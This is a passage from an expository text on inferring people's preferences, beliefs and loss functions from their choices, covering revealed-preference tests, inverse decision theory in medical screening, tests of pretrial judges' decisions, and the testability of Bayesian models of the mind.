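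The loss function was harder to find. With 2,000 trials at one exposure time, the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5 units of log-likelihood. A difference of 5 units means that one model makes the data about 150 times as probable as the other does, but it is only 0.0025 units per trial, and a small mistake elsewhere in the model could easily produce it. With the same number of trials split between two exposure times, the difference could exceed 20 units if people saw the pattern much more precisely at one exposure time than at the other.

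The 9,936 trials together clearly favoured a high exponent, such as 8, over squared error. The inferred prior was close to uniform, like the distribution of tilts in the experiment. An analyst who assumed squared error would have inferred a prior that favoured diagonals, and might have proposed a mistaken explanation for it.

An exponent of 8 is strange, however. It makes an error twice as large 256 times as bad, whereas the exponent of 1.67 that Körding and Wolpert measured for pointing makes it about 3 times as bad. People may care about errors in tilt very differently from errors in pointing. Or they may not minimise a power of the error, and a high exponent may only be the closest this family of models can come to their behaviour.

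### An exception: judging time

Variation in noise doesn't help with one of the most common models of how people judge durations. The model assumes Weber's law, under which the smallest difference a person can notice is proportional to the size of the stimulus, so the noise is constant in log units. It also assumes a lognormal prior, so the logarithm of the duration is normally distributed.

Suppose a woman's prior has a log mean of 0, so its median is 1 second, and a log standard deviation of 0.4. Her measurement on some trial corresponds to 1.5 seconds. The posterior is also lognormal, and its log mean is a weighted average of the measurement and the prior's log mean. The weight on the measurement is

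w = 0.16 / (0.16 + σ²),

and the posterior's log variance is (1 − w) · 0.16. If she minimises absolute error, she reports the posterior median, whose logarithm is w · log 1.5. If she minimises squared error, she reports the mean. The logarithm of a lognormal distribution's mean exceeds its log mean by half the log variance, so the logarithm of her estimate is

w · log 1.5 + (1 − w) · 0.08.

But this is also the log of the posterior median for someone whose prior has a log mean of 0.08 (a median of 1.083 seconds). The table shows the match at two noise levels.

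| Noise in log units | Weight on the measurement | Squared loss, log mean 0 | Absolute loss, log mean 0 | Absolute loss, log mean 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.405 s | 1.383 s | 1.405 s |
| 0.4 | 50% | 1.275 s | 1.225 s | 1.275 s |

The two explanations' predictions match exactly for every measurement and every amount of noise. Testing more noise levels therefore wouldn't show whether the participant minimises squared error and expects slightly shorter durations, or minimises absolute error and expects slightly longer ones.

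A power-law prior has the same defect when noise is constant in log units. Assuming absolute instead of squared loss then only makes the inferred prior fall off a little less steeply. Stocker and Simoncelli's measurements of perceived speed approximately met both conditions over the middle of their speed range. Even though they varied the contrast, their data in that range probably could not show which of the two losses people used.

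Hahn and colleagues also examined data on reproduced time intervals from Remington, Parks and Jazayeri (2018). A prior resembling a lognormal fitted well, but models with different exponents fitted equally well. The experiment had only one noise level, so Hahn and colleagues simulated a version with four, but the loss function remained unidentifiable.

They suggest changing the durations people expect. Suppose an experimenter trains the woman on durations that cluster around 0.61 and 1.65 seconds, with equal numbers in each cluster and a log standard deviation of 0.2 within each. If she minimises squared error, a rival account that assumes she minimises absolute error has to put 62% of the probability on the longer cluster. For a measurement of 1 second, halfway between the clusters in log units, both accounts predict an estimate of about 1.01 seconds when the noise is 0.1. When the noise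 is 0.4, the squared-error account predicts 1.10 seconds and the absolute-error account 1.27. She can no longer tell which cluster the duration came from, so the mean, which minimises squared error, stays between the clusters, while the median, which minimises absolute error, moves towards the more probable one.

Hahn and colleagues could identify the loss function in a simulation with two clusters and four noise levels, but not with one noise level. The method still needs to be tested on real people, who would have to learn the new durations without changing how much they mind errors. Experimenters often use feedback to teach such durations, but earlier interval-timing experiments suggest that it can affect the loss function people appear to use.

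### Where the proof stops

The proof applies when noise is low. Simulations gave similar results at realistic noise levels, although heavy noise can make the details of a prior impossible to recover. A researcher can simulate the planned experiment to check whether its noise is low enough.

The restriction to symmetric losses is more worrying. Hahn and colleagues leave asymmetric losses to future work, but these fitted best in all five tasks that Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf reanalysed. A researcher who fits only symmetric losses may mistake the effects of an asymmetric loss for those of a prior. Among symmetric losses, considering only powers of the error isn't very restrictive, because any smooth symmetric loss behaves much like a power when errors are small.

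The theorem also assumes that the observer is Bayesian, so it can identify which Bayesian model produced the data only if one did. Fitting the model to an observer who follows a rule of thumb might still give precise estimates of a prior and an exponent. Hahn and colleagues recommend simulating reports from the fitted model and checking that they reproduce the biases and variability of the real reports.

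### Yes-or-no decisions in medicine

Some decisions have only two options, such as whether to treat a patient. As with the umbrella, the best rule is to act once the probability reaches a threshold c. Let a be how much worse it is to treat than not to treat someone who is healthy, and let b be how much worse it is not to treat than to treat someone who is ill. At the threshold, the expected losses from treating, (1 − c) · a, and from not treating, c · b, are equal, so

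c = a / (a + b).

A doctor who treats a suspected heart attack once its probability reaches 5% acts as though missing one is 19 times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

The name "inverse decision theory" comes from work on cervical cancer screening. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, noted that researchers can often estimate the probabilities in a medical decision but struggle to specify the losses, which combine patients' health with money. If doctors widely accept a procedure, researchers can work backwards to find the set of losses that would make it optimal.

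Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, had outlined the calculation for a conference. Under the standard procedure, a woman with an abnormal Pap smear had a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification. If that was also abnormal, she had a biopsy, and doctors treated her only if the biopsy was positive. The researchers assumed that this procedure was optimal and took the accuracy of each test from the literature and a sample of 624 women. The expected loss of any alternative procedure therefore had to be at least as high, and each comparison limited the values the losses could take.

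For instance, they found that skipping the biopsy would be better if unnecessary treatment was less than 1.4 times as bad as the extra biopsy. To see roughly where such a number comes from, suppose the biopsy never errs and a fraction h of the women who reach it are healthy. Skipping it saves one biopsy per woman but leads to h unnecessary treatments per woman on average, so skipping is better if an unnecessary treatment is less than 1/h times as bad as a biopsy. A limit of 1.4 would correspond to an h of about 71%.

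The 2006 analysis found evidence for the standard procedure. In *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007), much the same team, concluded that it was probably not optimal and preferred a biopsy for every woman with a positive Pap smear. A procedure can beat one alternative and lose to another, so the result of such an analysis depends on which alternatives the researchers include.

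Davies and colleagues describe two uses for the method. If a procedure is optimal, researchers can use the method to learn something about the losses. If it isn't, they can find the losses that would make it optimal and ask whether anyone could reasonably hold them. The second use is close to Körding's proposal, because implausible losses are a reason to question the rest of the account.

### Why uncertain cases reveal more

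Laidlaw and Russell use the example of quarantining a traveller to explain why preferences are easier to infer from decisions made under uncertainty. If a perfectly accurate test shows no disease, almost nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision doesn't show how someone weighs public health against personal freedom. But if the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people who weigh these things differently may decide differently.

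They also calculated how many decisions an analyst needs to watch. To estimate the threshold c to within ε, it is enough to see one case whose probability lies within ε above the threshold and one within ε below it. The decision maker acts in one and not in the other, so the threshold must lie between them. Let p_c be the density of cases near the threshold, so that a random case falls within ε of it on a given side with probability at least p_c · ε. The analyst succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ after

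m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

decisions. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the cases are spread evenly over all probabilities, p_c is 1 and 74 decisions are enough. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the analyst needs about 740. If every case is clear-cut, p_c is zero and no number of decisions is enough.

Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can guarantee this accuracy for every such problem with fewer than

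ln(1/(2δ)) / (8 · p_c · ε)

decisions. That is only about 6 in the even case, so there may be some room for improvement. But both bounds grow in proportion to 1/(p_c · ε), and a cleverer method can't avoid that. An analyst who can choose which cases to observe should therefore look for ones near the suspected threshold.

The result extends to decision makers who ignore some of the available information. For example, an emergency doctor might go by blood pressure and heart rate and ignore the patient's electrocardiogram. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a heart attack based on the first two, and a 40% chance based on all three. If she sends him home, an analyst who thinks she used all three will conclude that her threshold is above 40%, when her decision shows only that it is above 10%. If the analyst knows what she ignores, the same bound on the number of decisions applies, with probabilities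 based only on the information she uses. If the analyst also has to infer what she ignores, the proof needs a further technical condition, and the bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Laidlaw and Russell show that if we assume only that the doctor's decisions are nearly as good as the best ones, we can't identify the threshold even with unlimited data. The auctions had a similar problem, because many different bids earned almost as much as the best one.

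The same approach can test whether a doctor treats groups of patients alike. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating her threshold separately for patients with and without insurance, and treating a difference as possible evidence of unfairness. But the thresholds could also differ if she cares equally about both groups and misjudges the risk in one. The proofs rule this out by assuming that her probabilities are correct, given the information she uses. Without that assumption, the analyst can't separate her beliefs from her losses using her threshold, even with more observations of uncertain cases.

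### Asking people what they believe

The most direct way to separate utility from belief is to ask people what they believe. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argued that economists should measure people's beliefs as probabilities instead of assuming that people know the true probabilities. He thought that assumption was often extremely implausible. For example, labour economists disagree about how much education raises earnings, so teenagers are unlikely to know.

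The ultimatum game shows how much can depend on beliefs. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that they care about fairness. Manski compared proposers who want only their own money with fair-minded ones, who maximise the product of the two players' payoffs. He gave each kind three possible beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. For a sum of $10, their best offers are:

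| Believed chance that the other player accepts | Selfish proposer | Fair-minded proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% at $5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| Rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% at $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% at $10 | $5.00 | $6.67 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, and two of those four are selfish. If an experimenter asks proposers what they expect, the experimenter can use their offers to tell selfish from fair-minded proposers in the top and bottom rows. In the middle row both kinds offer $5, so the experimenter would have to change the game as well. For instance, if the other player had to accept any offer, the selfish proposer would offer nothing and the fair-minded one would still offer $5.

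Manski found that people answer such questions, which economists had long distrusted, about as willingly as other survey questions, and that they use the whole range from 0 to 100%. Their answers are accurate on some subjects and far off on others. In a 1994 survey, American men in the labour force put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15% on average, and 15% of those in the next year's sample had none. The men put their chance of a burglary at 16%, but only 5% of the later sample reported one.

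Measuring a person's beliefs can be most useful when they are inaccurate. Suppose a man would pay at most $200 a year for an alarm that he thinks would prevent any burglary, and the actual risk of burglary is 5% a year. If the analyst assumes that he knows the actual risk, a burglary seems to be as bad for him as losing $4,000. If he thinks the risk is 16%, a burglary is only as bad for him as losing $1,250. His belief doesn't have to be correct for the inference to work, as long as he reports the belief he acts on.

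Researchers can't easily verify whether people do this. Survey respondents usually have no incentive to think carefully or answer honestly. Researchers can pay them for accuracy, for example with a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and what happens (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). Someone who maximises her average reward should then state her true belief. But suppose she is averse to risk, with a utility equal to the square root of the reward. If she thinks an event is 80% likely, she should say about 74%, because a less extreme answer gives her a larger reward if the event doesn't happen. To correct for this, the analyst would need to know her utility function, which the measured belief was supposed to help reveal.

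Rounding matters too, because most answers away from the extremes are multiples of 5. If the man with the alarm thinks his risk is 7% but says 5%, the inferred loss rises from about $2,860 to $4,000. An answer of 50% may mean that the person thinks the chances are even or that they have no idea.

Manski suggests letting people answer with a range if they don't have a single probability in mind. If the man says his chance of a burglary is between 10% and 40%, the analyst can conclude only that a burglary would be as bad for him as losing between $500 and $2,000.

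## Testing whether any utility function fits the choices

Even with well-designed observations, an analyst can infer a utility function that had no part in producing the behaviour. As Körding warned, an analyst who searches without limits will always find some utility function, prior or likelihood that makes the behaviour optimal, whether or not the person maximises anything.

*How (Not) to Do Decision Theory* (Dekel and Lipman, 2010) gives the example of a man who buys insurance. We could say that he just likes buying insurance policies, which explains the purchase and nothing else. If we say instead that he dislikes risk, we also predict something about how he invests his savings, and that prediction could be wrong.

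To test whether someone maximises a utility function, the analyst has to restrict the function enough to rule out some possible behaviour, though very mild restrictions can do this.

### Choices that no increasing utility function fits

A woman goes to the market twice. The first time, rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, and she buys 1 kilo of rice and 2 of beans for $5. The second time, the prices are swapped, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 1 of beans, again for $5. On each visit, the basket she chose on the other visit would have cost only $4.

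Suppose only that her utility function is increasing, so more of either food is always better. On the first visit she could have bought the second basket and spent the remaining dollar on extra food, so she must prefer the first basket to the second. By the same reasoning, her second visit shows that she prefers the second basket to the first. No utility function can rank each basket above the other, so no increasing utility function fits her choices.

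The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that contradictions like this are the only obstacle to fitting a utility function. Buying basket A when basket B cost no more reveals that the person likes A at least as much as B. Such comparisons can form a chain, from A to B, B to C and so on. The choices satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference if no chain leads from any basket A to one that the person bought when A was strictly cheaper. Choices that satisfy the axiom are rationalisable, meaning that at least one increasing utility function makes them all optimal.

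An analyst can also run the test by looking for numbers. Write x_i for the basket bought on occasion i and p_i for the prices. The purchases pass if the analyst can find a utility U_i and a positive number λ_i for each occasion, such that for every pair of occasions

U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j · (p_j · x_i − p_j · x_j).

The bracket is the difference in cost between the two baskets at occasion j's prices, and λ_j is the value of an extra dollar on that occasion. For the woman at the market, the two inequalities are U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂ and U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no such numbers exist.

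When the numbers do exist, the analyst can use them to build a utility function. This function is always concave, so extra food never becomes more valuable as the buyer gets more of it. If any increasing function fits purchases made at fixed prices, then a concave one does too, and the analyst can't conclude from those purchases that the buyer's real utility function isn't concave.

### Measuring the failure, and checking that failure was likely

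One careless purchase can make a person fail the test, so Afriat proposed an efficiency index that measures how bad the contradictions are. The analyst counts a purchase as evidence of a preference over another basket only if that basket cost no more than a fraction e of what the person spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear, so someone with no contradictions scores 1. For the woman at the market it is 0.8, because 80% of $5 is $4, which is what the other basket would have cost. We can think of her as wasting up to a fifth of her money.

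A high score means little if almost anyone would get one. In 1987 Stephen Bronars suggested comparing people with simulated buyers who spend their whole budget at random. Such a buyer's purchases on the two trips to the market contradict each other only if they buy less than 1.67 kilos of rice on the first trip and less than 1.67 kilos of beans on the second. If every affordable amount is equally likely, each of these has a probability of one third, so the buyer fails only one time in nine. Passing on these two trips is therefore very weak evidence that someone is maximising anything.

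Some purchase data can't fail the test, whatever the buyer chooses. If prices stay the same and only her budget grows, she could never have afforded the later basket on the earlier trip, so her purchases can't contradict each other. Adding more trips makes a failure possible only if prices change enough for the budget lines to cross.

### An experiment with 1,182 people

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this kind of test on 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 choices about how to divide points between a blue and a red account. The computer then picked one of the accounts, with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between the accounts varied at random, so an extra blue point might mean giving up two red points on one screen and only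 half a red point on another. The accounts corresponded to rice and beans, and the exchange rate to their prices.

The test was hard to pass by choosing at random. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who did so, and every one violated the axiom. Their average efficiency score was 0.659, compared with 0.881 for the real participants. More than half of the participants scored above 0.925, but only about 5% of the simulated people did, so random choice clearly doesn't explain the participants' behaviour.

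Still, only 22.8% of them had no violations. Read strictly, this means the other 77% were not maximising any fixed, increasing utility function of the points. Dekel and Lipman argue against rejecting a model for this reason alone, because every model leaves things out and almost all are strictly false. The size of the failure is more informative, although there is no natural cut-off. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, which 45.2% of the participants exceeded. Choi and colleagues also looked for the largest set of each person's choices that passed the test, and on average it contained 22.4 of the 25. So for most people, a utility function could account for nearly all of their choices.

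Households also had 15–19% more wealth on average when the person in charge of their finances scored one standard deviation higher, after allowing for income, education and several other differences. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reflects a general ability to make decisions. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the score measures more than how carefully people used a mouse during the experiment.

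A perfect score doesn't show that someone chose well. A person who puts every point in the blue account on every screen scores 1, because a utility function that counts only blue points fits perfectly. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay, so whenever blue points are more expensive, she could have had more points with the same chance of winning them. A perfect score also doesn't show that the person was using the function that fits. Someone who always splits the points equally to avoid thinking about it also scores 1, and the analyst would infer that she is infinitely averse to risk.

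### A stricter test for expected utility

Afriat's condition allows any increasing utility function over pairs of amounts. If the person maximises expected utility and knows that the accounts are equally likely to pay, her choices must satisfy a stricter condition.

For example, suppose a blue point costs $1 and a red point $2, and she takes 1 blue point and 2 red ones for $5. This choice passes Afriat's test, as any single choice does, but no increasing utility for points can make it maximise expected utility, because 2 blue points and 1 red one would have given her the same chances of the same payoffs for $4. Choi and colleagues tested for this mistake by adding a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the accounts and their prices swapped. This lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733.

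Choices can pass even this test and still be inconsistent with expected utility. Suppose a red point always costs $1, and the participant makes these three choices:

| Price of a blue point | Points she chose | Cost | Points she could have had instead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 2 blue, 4 red | $12 | 1 blue, 7 red | $11 |
| $3 | 7 blue, 10 red | $31 | 4 blue, 16 red | $28 |
| $5 | 1 blue, 16 red | $21 | 2 blue, 10 red | $20 |

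The accounts are equally likely to pay, so the expected utility of each option is the average of the utilities of its two payoffs. Her first choice implies that going from 1 point to 2 is worth more to her than going from 4 to 7. Her second implies that going from 4 to 7 is worth more than going from 10 to 16. Her third implies that going from 10 to 16 is worth more than going from 1 to 2. These comparisons form a cycle, so no utility for points can satisfy all three, even though her choices and their mirror images pass Afriat's test.

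Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou showed in 2020 that a finite check can establish whether any utility function fits, so the analyst doesn't have to try infinitely many. The analyst lists the payoffs that appear in the person's choices and adds zero, which in the example gives 0, 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 16. The choices fit expected utility if the analyst can assign increasing utilities to these numbers so that each chosen option is at least as good as every affordable option made up of payoffs on this list, and strictly better than any of those that cost less than the chosen one. The test doesn't assume that people dislike risk, though an analyst can add that requirement.

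Polisson and his colleagues also calculated an efficiency index for expected utility. In the example, the contradiction among the three choices disappears if each budget is only about 5% smaller, so an analyst might reasonably attribute it to carelessness. The index for expected utility can never be higher than the one for increasing utility functions in general, so a good score on this stricter test is better evidence that expected utility describes the person.

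### Judges who decide about release before trial

In these experiments, the researchers set the prices and the odds. Outside the laboratory, analysts often don't know what a decision maker believes or all that she has seen. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) develops a test for such cases and applies it to New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial.

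The judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant won't return to court. A judge who maximises expected utility should therefore behave like the doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, and detain a defendant once that risk reaches a threshold. The threshold depends on how she weighs unnecessary detention against a missed court date. Rambachan's test allows for any threshold, and for the judge learning things in the courtroom that aren't in the records. But it assumes her beliefs are accurate, so that her risk estimates for defendants with the same recorded characteristics are right on average.

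The test also has to assume that some of a defendant's characteristics, such as previous arrests, affect only the judge's estimate of the risk and not her threshold. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Other characteristics, such as age, can change the threshold, perhaps because she is more lenient with the young. If every recorded characteristic could change the threshold, she could have a different one for each kind of defendant, and some set of thresholds would fit almost any pattern of decisions.

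Under this restriction, among defendants of the same race and age, everyone the judge releases should be at or below her threshold, and everyone she detains should be at or above it. So no group she releases should miss court more often than a group she detains would have if released.

Nobody sees what detained defendants would have done if released. If the analyst sets no limit on how many would have failed to return to court, the judge might have had perfect foresight and detained only those people, and again no decision could count against her. Rambachan could set a limit because New York assigns cases to judges almost at random within each court and shift.

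Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 12 of them miss court. If the 10 she detains would all have missed it too, the total would be 22, so at most 22 of the 100 would miss court if everyone were released. The strict judge releases 60, and 6 of them miss court. Because her defendants are similar, at most 16 of the 40 she detains (40%) would have missed it. If 45% of the people she releases from another group of the same race and age miss court, she has ranked the two groups wrongly. She could have reduced the number who missed court, without detaining more people overall, by releasing more from the first group and fewer from the second. If her beliefs are accurate, no threshold and no private information can justify her decisions.

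Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013. Together they heard 243,118 cases. A computer model predicted each defendant's risk from the records, using the outcomes of other judges' cases. Rambachan then divided the defendants into ten groups by predicted risk and looked for groups that a judge had ranked wrongly. The table gives the share of the 25 judges who failed. With so many judges, a few might fail by chance, and the last column corrects for this.

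| What may affect a judge's threshold | Judges who failed | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defendant | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

So at least five of the 25 judges failed under every version. The version in the last row has the highest failure rate, even though it gives judges more freedom than the one in the second row. This can happen because Rambachan formed new risk groups for each version, so the tests don't compare exactly the same defendants.

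*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) also reports variations of the test, since judges might care about new crimes as well as missed court dates. At least 20% of judges still failed when the test let them weigh missed court dates, non-violent crimes and violent crimes separately. At least 64% failed when it combined missed court dates and any new arrest into a single outcome. The paper also measures how many decisions were affected among judges who failed the main test before the correction. With thresholds that could depend on race and age, the analyst would have to set aside groups containing about 31% of the median judge's decisions before the rest fitted.

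The largest errors all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk, and the judges seemed to react too little to the difference between them. But a judge can also fail the test because the exclusion restriction is false. Rambachan and Ludwig point to family circumstances, which the records leave out. Suppose a judge knows that single parents often miss court because they have no childcare, but she is reluctant to jail them because of their children. She would release a high-risk group for a defensible reason, with accurate beliefs about their risk, and the test would count this as a mistake. Trying several restrictions makes the conclusion more credible, but none of them covers a motive that depends on something missing from the records. The results also describe New York's system before it changed substantially in 2019.

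### Noise that can fit any behaviour in a game

Random errors can also make a model untestable. In a quantal response equilibrium, the kind of model that Goeree and colleagues fitted to auctions, players choose noisily, and each player's expected payoffs account for the other players' noise. One way to model this noise is to add a random disturbance to each option's payoff before the player picks the option with the highest total.

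In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose defecting always pays a player $1 more, whatever the other does, but 90% of people cooperate. A model in which players want only money and choose noisily can still fit this behaviour, which looks like strong evidence against it. Suppose the noise adds $2 to the apparent payoff from cooperating nine times in ten, subtracts $18 one time in ten, and doesn't affect the payoff from defecting. The noise averages zero, so the model has no general bias towards cooperation. But cooperating looks $1 better nine times in ten, so the model predicts exactly 90% cooperation.

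Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium, a model that adds random disturbances to players' payoffs, can fit any pattern of behaviour in any single normal-form game unless the analyst restricts the disturbances enough. A close fit to one game may therefore show only that the analyst was free to choose the distribution of the disturbances.

The usual restriction is that the disturbances to different options are independent and have the same distribution, as they do under the softmax rule. People must then choose the more profitable of two options at least as often as the other, so cooperation in the example can't exceed 50%, and the observed 90% would refute the model. Another approach is to assume that the disturbances have the same distribution in several games. Whatever that distribution is, cooperation must then stay the same or fall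 if the advantage of defecting rises from $1 to $3. Goeree and colleagues used a similar idea when they compared two auctions.

These restrictions are also assumptions about people. If most players enjoy cooperating, the disturbances to the two options won't have the same distribution, and the model will fail even if players otherwise choose exactly as it describes. Putting the enjoyment into the utility function would be clearer, and the analyst could then test whether it also explains behaviour in other games.

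### Whether Bayesian models of the mind are testable

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Bayesian models of perception and thought. Matt Jones and Bradley Love objected in 2011 that much of this work explained behaviour as rational with too little explanation of how the mind produces it, which left the theories with too few constraints. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis went further in 2012, arguing that the models are unfalsifiable because researchers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in many arbitrary ways until a model fits. They also argued that simpler non-Bayesian theories usually predict the data just as well.

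Thomas Griffiths and colleagues replied in the same year that the critics had misunderstood what Bayesian models were for and hadn't compared the approach with specific alternatives. They see the Bayesian approach as a framework for asking why the mind works as it does, given the problems it has to solve, and they make no general claim that people carry out Bayesian calculations in their heads.

The research on perceived speed gives some support to both sides. Stocker and Simoncelli found that a normally distributed prior predicted people's choices badly, which shows that a specific Bayesian model can be tested and fail. But they then replaced the prior and kept the Bayesian framework, which is the kind of repair that Bowers and Davis complained about. Körding thought researchers should base a new model on an inferred function only if they could understand, and test, how it derives from properties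 of the world. In this case, researchers could measure how often things move at different speeds in everyday life and see whether the frequencies match the new prior. Without a check of this kind, the prior mostly summarises the choices it was inferred from.

Xue and Rahnev proposed a narrower, testable claim in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition* (2026). They hypothesized that the mind's procedure for a task includes a step that applies Bayes's rule. The person may have a false prior or misjudge the rewards, as long as she combines them by the rule. Researchers test this by comparing models that include the step with models that don't, to see which kind fits better.

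Suppose someone has to say whether a faint pattern belongs to category A or B. Her internal measurement averages +1 for A and −1 for B. If the categories are equally common, a person who applies Bayes's rule answers A whenever the measurement is above zero. A person who only compares the measurement with a fixed cut-off of zero does the same, so we can't tell the two apart from their answers.

Now suppose 80% of the patterns belong to A. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the first person should lower her cut-off to −0.69. If the noise doubles, she should lower it to −2.77, four times as far, because she should rely less on a noisier measurement and more on what she already expects. Someone who follows a simpler rule might lower the cut-off by the same amount whatever the noise when A is more common. An experiment that varies both the prior and the noise can therefore tell the two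 people apart. Xue and Rahnev suggest combining four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast, which gives 64 conditions for a model to fit.

They think confidence is a promising subject for such tests, because people's reports of how sure they are should be close to a posterior probability. Several comparisons have favoured models in which people base their confidence on the strength of the evidence without applying Bayes's rule, though Xue and Rahnev call these findings preliminary.

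The hypothesis is easier to refute than the claim that the mind is Bayesian, but the result still depends on which models the researchers compare, because a defender can always propose another model that applies Bayes's rule to a different kind of noise. Xue and Rahnev recommend simple tasks partly because such tasks leave fewer plausible models to try. Even if the hypothesis were refuted, Bayesian models could still be useful for describing what people's behaviour achieves.

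### The cost of a more flexible model

When a model fails, researchers often add something to it, such as another motive or another source of noise. A mathematical result from 2023 shows that expanding a Bayesian statistical model enough must reduce its identifiability, its falsifiability, or both. Identifiability here means how far the data are expected to move the analyst's beliefs about the model's unknown parameters away from the prior. Falsifiability means how well checks of the model's predictions can detect that it is wrong.

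In the four-person auction, a bidder offers 0.34 for an item worth 0.4 to her and 0.66 for one worth 0.8. If her utility function has a constant exponent r and she has no other motive, she should bid the same share of her value each time. Her bids are 85% and 82.5% of her values, so the model is false if she bids without error.

Suppose the analyst adds a parameter w for how much she enjoys winning, measured as extra profit. Her best bid becomes

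b = 3 · (v + w) / (3 + r).

With r = 0.75 and w = 0.025, the model fits both bids exactly. But two adjustable parameters can fit almost any two sensible bids, so although the model now explains these bids, they no longer test it. A third bid would test it, because all three would have to lie on the same straight line.

Next the analyst allows that the bidder may treat a probability p as p^a, which would change her bids in the same way as a different attitude to risk. Her bids must still lie on a straight line, so the model is as easy to refute as before, but the analyst can no longer work out how risk-averse she is from her bids in this auction, however many there are.

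A small addition can avoid both kinds of damage, and leaving out a real motive also does harm, as the earlier auctions showed. The 2023 result also implies that an analyst can limit the damage by giving the added parameters priors that rule out most values. For instance, if separate questions show that the bidder judges her chances accurately, the analyst can keep a close to 1 and estimate r again. The new estimate is then no more reliable than the evidence from those questions.

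## Finding which assumption failed

A wrong prediction counts against a whole model. To predict when a woman will take her umbrella, an analyst combines assumptions about her utilities, her beliefs, her slips, her options and the way she decides. If she does something else, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the analyst can't tell which by logic alone. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. An analyst faces the same problem when an inferred utility function differs from the expected one.

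Suppose the woman has said that carrying the umbrella is half as bad as getting wet. The analyst therefore expects her to take it when the forecast reaches 50%, but she takes it at 30%. She may exaggerate the forecast, or look only at the rain cloud icon on her phone. The analyst may have assumed she could wear her raincoat when it was at the cleaner's. She may also mind the rain more in January than she did in June, when she answered the question. Any of these explanations would make the model fit her choices, so a good fit is little evidence for whichever one the analyst tries.

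### Changing one thing at a time

To make progress, the analyst can change one part of the situation and predict what should stay the same:

1. Choose a change that should affect only one part of the model, such as the person's beliefs.
2. Work out what each rival explanation predicts after the change.
3. Infer the other parts of the model again from the new choices, and check whether they have moved.

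If a part that should have stayed fixed has changed, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false. If it hasn't changed, that is evidence for the model only if a rival explanation predicted a change.

Suppose an experimenter replaces the weather with an urn of 100 balls. The woman watches the experimenter count the blue balls into it, then decides whether to carry her umbrella across a courtyard. Someone then draws a ball, and a sprinkler comes on if it is blue. She minds carrying the umbrella and getting wet as much as before, so C/L should stay the same. She will start taking the umbrella at 30 blue balls if she trusted the forecast (C/L = 0.3), or at 50 if she treated a 30% forecast as a 50% chance of rain (C/L = 0.5).

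Changing the stakes is a much weaker test of these two explanations. Suppose she starts carrying a laptop to work, which makes getting wet twice as bad. If she trusts the forecast, C/L falls to 0.15 and so does her threshold. If she exaggerates the forecast, C/L falls to 0.25, and her threshold is the forecast she hears as 25%. That forecast depends on how she exaggerates. Suppose she multiplies the odds of rain by a constant, which shifts every forecast by the same amount in log odds. Hearing 30% as 50% turns odds of 3 to 7 into even odds, so the constant is 7/3. A 25% chance is odds of 1 to 3, and dividing by 7/3 gives odds of 1 to 7, so her threshold is a forecast of 12.5%, compared with 15% if she trusts the forecast.

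Only forecasts between 12.5% and 15% can then separate the two explanations. If forecasts come in steps of 10 percentage points, none will fall in that range. If they come in whole percentages spread evenly from 0 to 100, only 13% and 14% will, and the woman will hear one of those on about seven mornings a year. With the urn, any number of blue balls from 30 to 49 can separate the explanations.

The table adds the possibility that she follows her phone's rain cloud, which appears at 30%.

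| Change | Threshold if she trusts the forecast | Threshold if she hears 30% as 50% | Threshold if she follows the rain cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urn replaces the forecast | 30% | 50% | No prediction |
| Getting wet becomes twice as bad | 15% | 12.5% | 30% |
| Carrying the umbrella becomes twice as bad | 60% | Only if rain is certain | 30% |

The laptop is a good test of whether the person follows the rain cloud, because someone who does will make the same choice with or without a laptop. A heavier umbrella would distinguish all three explanations, but only if the analyst sees enough mornings when the forecast chance of rain is high.

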